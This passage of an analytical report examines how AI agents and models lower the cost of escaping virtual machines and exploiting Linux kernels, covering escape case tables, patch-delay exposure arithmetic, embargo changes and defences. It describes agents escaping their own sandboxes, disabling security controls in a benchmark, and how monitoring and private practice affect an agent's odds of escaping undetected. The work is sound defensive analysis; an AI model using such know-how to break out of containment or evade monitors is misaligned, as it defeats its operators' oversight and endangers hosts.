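| The same, kernel updated, round 2 | GPT 5.6-Cyber | Updated the host | Unknown | Unknown | Escape with known flaws |
| The same, with new QEMU and libslirp, round 3 | GPT 5.6-Cyber | Updated and restarted the host | Stretches of about 12 hours | Unknown | Escape with three zero-days and one known flaw |
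| Firecracker, Trail of Bits test | GPT 5.6-Cyber | Set the task | Unknown | Unknown | Host crash, no escape |
| Vercel Sandbox, company's own test | Unnamed open-weight model | Set the task | Unknown | Unknown | No escape |
| Vercel Sandbox, live | pwn.ai with GPT-5.6 Sol | Led the research and checked the findings | Three days to the first discovery | $50,000 payment, reported second-hand | Read host memory |
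| Copy of Vercel's set-up, in the laboratory | pwn.ai with GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Seven weeks at most | Covered by the same payment | Ran code on the host |
| DigitalOcean VM on AMD, live | Yomtov; no AI role established | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Read about 127 GB of host memory |
| Terra's own AMD server | Yomtov; no AI role established | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Changed host memory |

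An agent working almost alone escaped from an ordinary virtual machine on an old system, and specialists directing a model broke a hardened one. The table lists two attempts by an agent to escape from a hardened microVM by itself, and both failed. The published cases therefore support a large fall in the cost of attacking ordinary virtual machines, and a smaller fall for the hardened kind that large cloud providers use, where attackers still need expert labour. But both failures date from August or earlier, and agents have improved too fast since then for those results to be a good guide to what agents could do in December.

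The table's cost column has only one entry, which is a price rather than a cost. The table also gives times, but they cover different parts of the work. The hour in the first round was spent turning a published flaw into an exploit that almost worked. The three days at pwn.ai were spent finding a new flaw in a hard target, with expert help. The 12-hour stretches covered finding, confirming and exploiting flaws in a soft target. In every case the attackers also had a private machine that they could crash as often as they liked. Such a machine already cost little for software that anyone can download, such as Linux and QEMU, and agents haven't changed that. A commercial hypervisor that needs special hardware or an expensive licence would cost more to practise on, but none of these tests involved one.

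### More escapes, often in the same place

Escapes from KVM were once rare enough that each was notable. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, published what he believed was the first public account of an escape through KVM's own code. In about five months of 2026, four flaws became public that let a guest reach a Linux host's memory or take over the host: Januscape in July, a flaw on ARM processors in September (The Hacker News, *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access*, 2026), PwnEscape in October, and the AMD flaw in November. Tencent's Vghost would be a fifth, but it affects the host in only one configuration.

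Of these five, only PwnEscape and Vghost have an established AI role, so the evidence doesn't support crediting AI with the whole increase. Google also now offers a reward for KVM escapes, which it did not do in 2021, and this gives people a reason to look for them.

Wilhelm's escape, Januscape, the ARM flaw and the AMD flaw all involve nested virtualisation. Wilhelm chose to study it on AMD because earlier searches of Intel's version had succeeded and AMD's share of the server market was growing. Other people can follow the same reasoning, and so can a model given their accounts. With so many searchers looking in the same place, two of them are more likely to find the same flaw, so an attacker who wants an escape that will keep working has a reason to look somewhere less obvious, as Yibelo's team did in the networking code. Cheap attempts should help most in those less obvious places.

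An attacker may not need a new flaw. Across the three rounds against QEMU and KVM, the agent used seven flaws, four of which were already public or fixed in the newest version of the software. It used a zero-day only after Dinaburg had replaced most of the software that came with the old system, and even then its chain included a flaw whose existing fix had not reached the system.

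## The time between a fix and its installation

A fix reaches attackers on the same day as everyone else, and Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug". In an open-source program such as Linux, anyone can read the changed lines, which usually show where the mistake was. With closed software, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find what changed.

Publishing a fix therefore starts a race between the people writing an exploit and the people installing the fix. Carlini and colleagues say that an exploit for a known flaw used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks, and the median in RAND's records was 22 days. At that median, a firm that updated after 30 days would have been exposed for about eight days, if someone had written an exploit. Waiting was reasonable when attackers were this slow, because a faulty update can take down working machines, and a firm that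 waits lets others discover the fault first.

### Exploits for known Linux flaws

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first instruction.

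Carlini and colleagues published costs for two of these exploits. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They chose these two to show off the model's abilities, so the others were probably no harder. At $2,000 each, all 40 attempts would have cost $80,000, or about $3,800 per working exploit, counting failures. That is about a third of the $12,000 in labour that a typical exploit in RAND's records required, and the saving in time is much larger.

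The model may be less effective against a flaw whose fix came out yesterday. These flaws had been public for over a year, and in a few cases the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for new flaws. The exploits also depend on how the kernel was built, so an attacker would have to adapt them to other machines. The two exploits with published costs need a network permission that most hardened machines do not grant.

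The result matters most for containers, because they share the host's kernel. An attacker in a virtual machine would still need a second exploit to get through the hypervisor.

Models gained this ability quickly. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla then fixed, but the model turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so it measured only the first step of an attack, not an escape from the sandbox.

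### How much exposure the extra speed adds

Count the days from the publication of the fix. A machine is exposed from the day an exploit exists until the day its owner installs the fix:

**exposure = days until installation − days until an exploit exists**

If the owner installs the fix first, the exposure is zero.

| Owner installs the fix after | Exposure if an exploit takes 14 days | Exposure if it takes 1 day |
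|---|---|---|
| 2 days | None | 1 day |
| 14 days | None | 13 days |
| 30 days | 16 days | 29 days |
| 43 days | 29 days | 42 days |

For the firm that updates after 30 days, a fourteenfold gain in the attacker's speed raises exposure from 16 days to 29, which is less than double because the firm was already exposed for most of that time. The firm that updates after two weeks loses the most, because it goes from no exposure to almost two weeks of it. Even a firm that updates in two days is now exposed for one day.

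Further gains in the speed of writing exploits will hardly matter. Writing an exploit in an hour instead of a day adds less than a day of exposure. Defenders can still reduce their exposure a lot by installing fixes sooner. If an exploit takes a day to write, a firm that cuts its installation delay from 30 days to ten cuts its exposure from 29 days to nine.

But the table covers only one exploited flaw, and cheap exploits should also increase the number of flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose that attackers used to write exploits for one fix in 20 and now write them for four in 20. Over 20 fixes, the firm that updates after 30 days goes from 16 days of exposure to 116, if the periods of exposure don't overlap. Faster exploit writing contributes a factor of 1.8 to that increase, and the larger number of exploits contributes a factor of four.

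Hypervisor fixes have been arriving often enough to leave almost no gap between one period of exposure and the next. Openwall (2026), which runs a private mailing list that gives Linux distributions early warning of flaws, lists two escapes from KVM on ordinary Intel and AMD servers: Januscape, which became public on 6 July, and Zapscape, which became public on 6 August. If both flaws affected a host, its owner installed each fix after 30 days and each exploit took a day to develop, the host was exposed for 58 of the 61 days from 6 July. If each exploit took 14 days, the host was exposed for 32.

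### What attackers have actually done

The best data for 2026 come from VulnCheck, a security company that catalogues flaws attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts the days between a flaw's entry in CVE, the public register of flaws, and the first evidence that someone exploited it. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, when VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue.

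Eighty days is far longer than the half-day that Mythos Preview needed, partly because attackers often start using a flaw long after it is published. The median can also fall without attackers working faster. New CVE entries grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. With so many recent flaws to choose from, attackers will tend to use newer ones. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that were over two years old fell from 26% to 19%.

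The same counts contain a better sign of acceleration. Attackers first exploited 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, so the pace nearly doubled. A monthly update schedule leaves these flaws open. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. Garrity also finds that the number exploited within 31 days, including those exploited before publication, has stayed at roughly 200 per half-year since 2024. So attackers may be turning published flaws into exploits faster without starting more early attacks overall.

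The series has biases that matter for escapes. It records when somebody noticed an attack, which may be long after attacks began. A third of the flaws were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins, and companies that watch WordPress closely were among the most frequent first reporters. An escape from a virtual machine is harder to detect. The Hacker News reports that no guidance exists for detecting past attempts to exploit the AMD flaw of November, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

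Other organisations publish very different numbers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin on average a week before the fix. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A few flaws exploited long before their fixes can make the average negative even if most are exploited afterwards, so the figure doesn't show that attackers have become fast at studying fixes. For example, if they use one flaw 60 days before its fix and three others ten days after theirs, the average is minus 7.5 days. Mandiant (2026) also bases its metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, where zero-days are probably more common than elsewhere.

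Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time before a flaw joins the American government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. That list is much more selective than VulnCheck's. Of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its own decoy machines, the government had listed only 12. The measured time can therefore be 80 days or five depending on the list, a much larger difference than the year-to-year change in any series.

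All the series suggest that exploitation is getting faster, but none isolates the effect of AI. Mandiant judged that AI had not directly caused most of the breaches of 2025. VulnCheck's figures end in June 2026, so they can't reflect the stronger models that came out later.

### Why hosts get their fixes late

Defenders have meanwhile become slower. The more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43 (the last row of the table above). The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. So the delay is partly due to the number of flaws, which automated discovery increases.

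These figures cover all kinds of software. Patching a machine that hosts virtual machines poses further problems, most obviously the need to restart. A new kernel normally takes effect only when the host reboots, which stops every guest on it. QEMU runs as a separate program for each guest, so after an administrator installs a new version, running guests keep the old one until someone restarts or moves them.

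Operators can avoid the interruption by moving running guests to another host, but this requires spare machines. A provider that keeps one host in 20 empty has to update its hosts in about 20 rounds, which takes 40 hours at two hours a round, even if nothing goes wrong. If attackers have a working exploit one day after the fix is released, it will have existed for 16 hours by the time the last round finishes. Guests tied to a particular graphics card or a local disk may not be movable at all.

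Some of the delay comes before the owner can install the fix. Carlini and colleagues note that software makers usually hold fixes for the next scheduled release unless attackers are already using the flaw. Linux's developers merged the fix for November's AMD flaw on the 2nd, but finished kernels containing it came out on the 17th. Linux development normally happens in public, so an attacker who recognised the fix could have had a 15-day start. With a one-day exploit, even an owner who updated on the day of release would have been exposed for two weeks.

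Distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that most people install, can add much more delay. Many keep an old version of a program for years and copy selected fixes into it, a practice called backporting. Their maintainers look for fixes labelled as security fixes, but many important ones lack that label. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent used two flaws that the developers had fixed but never marked as security problems. Someone who promptly installs every security update from such a distribution can remain exposed to flaws like these until the next major upgrade.

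Linux developers have long preferred to fix flaws quietly, because they expected few people to notice the security fixes among thousands of ordinary changes. jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, showed one Linux security fix to three models. All three identified it as a security fix when the input included the developer's description. When the models were given only the changed code, one rated a security fix as certain, one as probable and one as unlikely. The test used one run per model and no ordinary changes for comparison, so it did not measure false alarms. But an attacker can tolerate many false alarms if a model does the checking, and leaving a security fix unlabelled may now delay defenders more than attackers.

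### Large clouds and firms with their own servers

DigitalOcean, a large provider, handled the AMD flaw with a live patch, which replaces the faulty part of a kernel while it runs, and told customers they didn't need to act. The Hacker News reports that firms running their own AMD hosts had to update the kernel or turn off nested virtualisation. DigitalOcean also had a head start, because the researcher had reported the flaw through its bounty programme. Linux's developers had known since 21 October, while most other owners of AMD hosts heard about it in mid-November.

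Cloud providers need to install fixes faster than firms with private servers do, because anyone with a payment card can rent a guest and attack from it. On a private server, an attacker first has to break into one of the firm's own guests. A firm could reasonably count that extra step as protection while its guests ran only its own software. If it runs AI agents in them, it loses that protection, because the possible attacker is already inside. The firm is then as exposed as a cloud and, if it is typical of those Verizon studied, takes about six weeks to install a fix.

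Official deadlines may not help much. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on how quickly federal agencies must install updates, partly because AI may leave them less time to react. The shortest deadline is three days, according to CyberScoop, and applies only to flaws that meet all four of CISA's criteria. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* lists them: the machine is exposed to the internet, attackers are known to have used the flaw, they can fully automate the attack, and it gives them control of the system. Other flaws get two weeks, two months or longer. A newly published escape will often miss the first two criteria, since many hosts aren't directly reachable from the internet and few people can tell whether anyone has used the flaw. An agency could then wait two weeks and still comply, even if attackers had a working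 exploit one day after the fix and the agency was exposed to it for the other 13.

### Shorter secrets

Someone who finds a flaw traditionally tells the software's maker in private and allows time for a fix, often 90 days. During this embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. The arrangement works only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

That assumption failed in May. Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, to the private list for distributions and asked for a five-day embargo. The fix was already public, and someone noticed it and published an explanation of the flaw. The embargo lasted four hours, according to Openwall's record. A second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim first did, jefftk writes. In RAND's records, by contrast,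 outsiders typically disclosed less than 1% of the flaws in a secret stock within 90 days. One case proves little about how often researchers find the same flaw independently, particularly since another widely publicised flaw had just drawn researchers to similar code.

Linux's developers changed their rules that month because so many people were reporting the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that duplicate AI reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI's help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. The finder must still withhold the program that triggers the flaw. For flaws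 that remain private, developers may hold a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. These limits are the same as in the earlier version of the page.

The new rule lets more people help with a fix, but it also lets attackers start working on an attack before a fix exists. Withholding the program that triggers the flaw probably slows them less than it used to, because a capable model can often write one from a description. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on how often attackers would have found the flaw anyway. The developers cite their experience on this but give no count.

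Distributions can't count on a warning from the kernel's security team either. In a May message quoted in *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, wrote that the team may not notify anyone ahead of time. The person who finds a flaw has to decide whether to tell the distributions.

Many flaws are still reported privately under an embargo. Openwall's list received 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The monthly medians show no steady decline, though September's was only about two days. The longest embargo lasted almost 58 days and ended with a public message dismissing the report as "AI slop". The four KVM escapes that became public between June and September were each embargoed for about five days. That gives a distribution on the list time to prepare an update, but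 a firm outside the list learns of the flaw only when the embargo ends, at the same time as attackers.

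## Defences that cost labour and defences that close a route

Installing fixes quickly protects a host only from flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. Against the rest, it relies on defences that make a flaw harder to use, or useless. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues argued that AI will weaken some of these defences far more than others. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some defences make exploitation tedious without making it impossible.
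2. Models run in large numbers get through tedious steps quickly.
3. Defences whose value comes mainly from tedium may therefore become much weaker.
4. Defences that impose a hard barrier remain important.

They give two examples of hard barriers. Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) loads the kernel at a random place in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know which addresses to target. W^X ("write xor execute", where "xor" means "exclusive or") lets a region of memory hold either data that a program can change or code that the processor can run, but never both.

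### Most hardening adds labour

Few specialists would dispute that some defences only make attacks more tedious. OpenBSD's *Mitigations and other real security features* defines mitigations as "inexpensive tweaks" that make attack methods harder to carry out. The amount of added difficulty is usually unknown. The security researcher halvarflake (2020) complained that developers often justify a mitigation by saying it "raises the bar", without any measurement. There is therefore no good baseline for how many hours of work each defence used to add for a human attacker.

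Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness*, compared 51 Linux kernel defences with 121 public exploits from 2015 onwards. They judged 31 obsolete or bypassable and 20 relatively secure. So people had found ways past most of these defences before models could. The "secure" rating partly reflects a lack of evidence, since they treated at least one defence as effective because no public exploit had beaten it.

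### What the defences do to a model's success rate

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether models get through the tedious work. The researchers gave agents 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, with two hours to turn each into a working exploit. They first ran the tasks with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with defences such as address randomisation switched on.

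| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.5's attempts cost an average of $34.55, or about $31,000 for all 898. If attempts cost the same whether or not the defences were on, each exploit cost $260 with the defences off and roughly $1,480 with them on, which is 5.7 times as much.

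A defence that multiplies costs by 5.7 adds about $56,000 to an exploit that would have taken $12,000 of human labour, but only about $1,200 to one that would have cost $260. So a defence that works by adding labour can lose most of its dollar value even if it multiplies the work by the same factor for models as for people.

The two-hour limit probably makes the defences look stronger than they are. In a separate test with the defences off, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours and showed no clear plateau by six hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after 30 minutes. More time helps a model that can join many steps together, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability worried Anthropic's testers most.

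*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) concludes, more sceptically, that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still takes human expertise at critical steps. Its agent tried published techniques and learned only from errors which ones did not fit the flaw. A trained person could rule those out beforehand, and had to step in before the exploit worked. But learning from errors is tedious work, and a model can make many errors on a private machine with little consequence. In a study published a month later, an agent did this kind of work alone.

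### Closed routes on Android

Android runs each app in its own sandbox on a shared Linux kernel. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the public fixes for Linux flaws and had it attack Android versions that still lacked them. The model had to start from an ordinary app, with all the usual protections on and no web search. They began with 152 flaws that looked relevant.

| Result | Flaws | Total model cost | Average per flaw |
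|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not trigger the flaw from an app | 114 | $426 | $4 |
| It triggered the flaw but produced no verified exploit | 21 | $20,692 | $985 |
| It produced a verified exploit | 17 | $6,488 | $382 |

The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of the agent's time. Each successful exploit cost $1,692, including all failed attempts and the initial screening. The agent also adapted some of the exploits to real Pixel phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

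The agent's failures support the distinction between defences that make an attack tedious and defences that block it. Of the 21 flaws that the agent triggered but did not fully exploit, it failed on 16 because it reached its limit of $1,250 per flaw, so an attacker with more money might have exploited some of them. Of the 114 that it could not trigger, over 60% needed permissions that an app doesn't have, and about 20% were in features that Android switches off. A bigger budget would not have removed those obstacles, though the agent may have given up too early on a few of the flaws.

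A closed route takes up almost none of the attacker's effort, because a capable agent sees that it is closed and moves on. An owner who judged these defences by the attacker's effort would therefore rank them in reverse order. The work factor suits defences that add labour, but defences that close routes are better measured by how many flaws they make useless.

### Is address randomisation a barrier?

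KASLR is a questionable example of a hard barrier, because Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview bypassed it. The model wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits that each combined two to four flaws. In some, one flaw revealed the kernel's location and another allowed changes to its memory. The model also found a place where the kernel exposes an address by design. In ExploitGym, 12 kernel exploits across all the models still worked with KASLR and another restriction turned on.

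The dispute is older than language models. In *KASLR*, spender (2013) called kernel address randomisation a failure and included a contribution from the creator of address randomisation for ordinary programs.

Both views make sense if "hard" describes a defence against a particular flaw, not against an attacker. A labour-raising defence lowers *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or raises *c*, the cost of an attempt. A hard barrier makes *p* zero. KASLR brings *p* close to zero for an attacker who can write to memory but not read it, since a wrong guess usually crashes the machine. It does almost nothing once the attacker finds a second flaw that reveals the address, so its strength is the labour needed to find that flaw.

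W^X fits the label better because it doesn't depend on a secret that can leak, but it closes only one route, and an attacker may still be able to misuse code already in memory. The distinction between tedium and barriers is therefore real, but a single defence can be both, so an owner has to ask which flaws each defence makes useless and how easily an attacker can find a different flaw.

### Layers and the remote Linux flaws

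Mythos Preview failed most clearly at attacking Linux remotely. It found several flaws that allow forbidden writes to the kernel's memory, many of which an outsider could trigger over a network. But after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence.

If an attack must pass several independent layers in one go, its chance of success is the product of its chances against each layer. With four layers and a 10% chance against each, one attempt in 10,000 gets through on average, so at $20 an attempt the expected cost of a break is $200,000. A fifth such layer raises that to $2 million. A patient attacker still faces this increase because every attempt costs money.

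The multiplication also helps the attacker when models improve. If the chance of defeating each of the four layers doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected cost falls sixteenfold, to $12,500. The multiplication no longer applies if the attacker can defeat the layers separately and keep each solution. Even at the original 10% chance, each layer then takes ten attempts on average, and all four cost $800. An attacker with a private copy of the target can often work this way, as the agent in the Trail of Bits test did when it assembled its four-flaw escape.

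A remote attacker can only send traffic and observe the replies, so it has fewer chances to work step by step. A program already on the machine can make many more kinds of request to the kernel, and Mythos Preview wrote several local exploits against the same kernel. Code in a container is also local, so the failed remote attacks are little evidence that containers are safe. A guest in a microVM has less access to the host's kernel than code in a container does, which puts it between the local and remote cases.

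The result also does not rule out an expensive remote exploit. Zero successes in 3,000 runs, for example, is consistent at the 95% level with a success rate of one in 1,000. At the average price of the OpenBSD runs, each exploit would then cost $20,000. Within several hours, the same model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and wrote a remote exploit that took over the machine. Two of the usual defences were missing from the relevant FreeBSD code.

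### Less code, and safer code

Isolation boundaries use both kinds of defence, and the simplest way to close routes is to reduce the attack surface. Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 Linux flaws. A simple filter, based mostly on which part of the kernel each flaw was in, removed 88% of them as irrelevant to an Android app. Trail of Bits lists a smaller example from its test, a QEMU flaw that the agent found but could not use because the virtual machine had no display.

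Firecracker applies this principle to the whole virtual machine. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that Amazon first ran Lambda, its service for short pieces of customers' code, on traditional virtual machines. Containers would have started faster, but they share the host's kernel, so Amazon's engineers kept the separate guest kernel and removed most of what surrounds it in a general-purpose virtual machine. A short-lived program that handles one web request doesn't need a simulated screen or an old disk controller, so including either would add the risk of a flaw with no benefit.

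Removing code makes it more likely that no usable flaw exists, but it doesn't make the remaining lines harder to search. Suppose there is an average of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines. A program of a million lines would have about ten, and one of 50,000 lines would have an average of 0.5. If flaws occur at random, the smaller program has a 61% chance of having none, in which case no amount of searching will succeed. In the other 39% of cases, the attacker may find a flaw sooner because there is less code to read. This is consistent with Firecracker's mixed record, in which one agent failed and a team of specialists later succeeded through the host's networking code.

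Memory-safe languages such as Rust close a different set of routes. Hu and colleagues put memory errors at 70% of the Linux kernel's published flaws. A memory-safe language could prevent most of these, but not all, since Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in such a language. The flaws that remain are more often errors of logic, in which the program does the wrong thing without accessing memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues say that these are harder to confirm automatically, because nothing crashes. A safer language can therefore make real flaws rarer and also make false leads take an attacker more work to rule out.

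### Filters and separate hardware

A program uses system calls to get services from the kernel. A filter permits only the calls that the program needs, so an attacker can't use a blocked call to reach a kernel flaw. The permissions that stopped the agent on Android work on the same principle.

A list of what to permit is much stronger than a list of what to forbid. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, the kind developers use to restrain coding agents. A model proposed ways to bypass the lists, and the researchers tested them by running them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Whoever writes such a list has to anticipate every bypass, and a model can keep trying variations.

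Policies that the operating system enforces do better. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), agents tried to keep a foothold on systems they had already entered. With the systems' own security controls switched on, no agent succeeded in more than 13.3% of 128 tasks, even with three tries each. Agents often mistook a refusal by the policy for an ordinary error, but a better model could correct that weakness. In some cases the agents had also disabled a control.

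Separate hardware closes routes that software can't. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that customers' virtual machines never share the processor's closest memory caches or run on the same core at the same time. This rules out leaks that depend on such sharing. Giving each customer a whole machine also makes a hypervisor escape useless for reaching another customer, although the attacker can still try the network and the provider's management systems. But it leaves equipment idle. If 20 customers each need a twentieth of a server, giving each their own takes 20 servers instead of one.

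### What a proof covers

Formal verification offers the strongest barrier available in software. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do and then prove, with a computer checking each step, that the code does it for every possible input, not just the sample that testing can cover.

The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel. Its proofs show that the code matches its specification, that the specification can enforce separation between programs, and that the compiled program matches the source code. If the proofs' assumptions hold, a family of attacks on its memory is impossible. The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). They cover only a single processor core and don't rule out leaks through timing.

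The proofs also don't cover the software that runs on top of the kernel, but seL4's design limits the damage from flaws in that software. Each virtual machine has its own monitor outside the kernel, so an attacker who takes over one monitor still can't reach another virtual machine.

The first proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. At the hypothetical researcher's salary, that is $2.2 million, or about $260 a line. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work. At such a cost, a proof of the whole Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, has never been realistic.

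*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem of size by splitting KVM into a small core and a larger set of untrusted services, so that verifying only the core was enough to prove the security of the whole. Amazon has since used a similar idea commercially in its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the company's main hypervisor. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' memory only through this program. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi, 2026) announced that it was available on all machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

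The proofs show that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data. The 2026 escapes from KVM violated this property. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. In a 2026 conference abstract, Becker, Chong and colleagues give a figure of about 330,000 and list what is still missing, including the management of some devices and of the signals devices use to interrupt the processor. The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

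An automated attacker wastes money on further attempts against the proved operations. It would do better to target the unproved operations, the processor or a mistake in the specification. That leaves much less to search, and the area shrinks as the proofs cover more of the system. Proofs may also become cheaper for the same reason as exploits, since a computer can check each attempt. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to help verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. Such a kernel is far simpler than a commercial hypervisor, so this is at most an early sign.

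### Limits on time and on failures

Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment for each use. With each reset, an agent attacking its own sandbox loses its notes and half-built exploits. A one-hour limit would have interrupted most of the successful Android exploits, which took a median of 14.3 hours. It would do little to stop an outsider who had built the exploit elsewhere and only needed to run it. Resets can be fast, and Rashidi cites a system that restores an earlier state in a few milliseconds. However, a time limit short enough to stop a long attack also stops long legitimate tasks.

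Monitoring attacks the assumption that retries are cheap. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt sets off an alarm that ends the attacker's access. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens has this chance of success:

**chance of escaping before detection = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)**

If *p* is 1% and nobody is watching, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. The chance of success falls to 50% if *d* is 1%, 9% if *d* is 10%, and 2% if *d* is 50%. The price of an attempt isn't in the formula, so cheaper models don't improve these odds. The crashes in the container tests suggest that failed attempts are often easy to notice.

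Private practice removes much of this benefit. The Android exploits worked in a median of 90% of trials once the agent had finished them. With *p* at 90%, an attacker has a 95% chance of success even if half of all failures end the attack. Monitoring is therefore most useful against an agent that must experiment on its own live boundary. It also has to be fast, because an alarm read the next morning comes too late to cut off access.

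### The defender's budget

halvarflake points out that most hardening imposes "a tax on someone, somewhere", and that security specialists with little experience of running services can underestimate it. The tax takes different forms. IsolateGPT, a system that keeps the parts of a language-model application apart, slowed most of the tested requests by less than 30%, according to Rashidi. If a firm's computing bill rose by 30% from $1 million a year, the extra $300,000 would pay for one and a half of the hypothetical researchers.

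The main burden of using seL4 is the expertise it requires, because the kernel is fast but comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful deployments involved its creators or several graduates of their university. Newer systems built on seL4 make this easier. A second-year student wrote a network driver for one of them, LionsOS, in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. But software that needs Linux still has to run in a virtual machine on seL4, which slows it somewhat. Amazon's customers can avoid the engineering by renting the company's proved component, as long as their software runs on Graviton5.

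Reducing the attack surface can require little from a system's owner by comparison. Amazon built Firecracker partly because its customers wanted programs to start faster, and the stripped-down design helped both speed and security. The owner gives up features such as a display or nested virtualisation, but many owners never use them. Some defences require even less and still go unused. Hu and colleagues found that Linux distributions had largely neglected four effective kernel protections, and that four of the ten distributions they examined had unsuitable settings.

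## When defenders run the same search

The owner of a boundary can also run the attacker's search and fix what it finds. The search costs the same whoever runs it. The thousand OpenBSD runs, for example, would have cost $20,000 whether a criminal or OpenBSD's own developers ran them. But attackers and defenders can do different things with the results.

A defender can search code for flaws before any customer runs it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. The defender can also consult the people who wrote the program. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw and doesn't have to repair anything, while the defender has to write fixes that break nothing else and get thousands of users to install them.

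### Do flaws run out?

Defensive searching works in the long run only if it leaves attackers noticeably fewer flaws to find. Researchers were already arguing about this twenty years ago, when Rescorla doubted in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that such searching did much good.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and reports it. The published fix then helps attackers break into machines that don't have it yet. If the researcher stays silent, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability *r*. That attacker uses the flaw in secret for a while, and the public attacks follow once it becomes known. So reporting reduces the expected harm only if:

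**r × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm**

If the two harms are equal, *r* has to be over 50%. If *r* is 5.7%, the yearly rate in RAND's records, the secret harm has to be more than 16 times the public harm.

Rescorla estimated *r* from how quickly the supply of flaws was running out, since two people will rarely find the same flaw in a program with an almost endless number of them. The data were 1,391 flaws from a public database. Flaws introduced in 1999 clearly became rarer with time, but those from 1997, 1998 and 2000 did not. Even the most favourable estimate gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, and the data were consistent with no decline.

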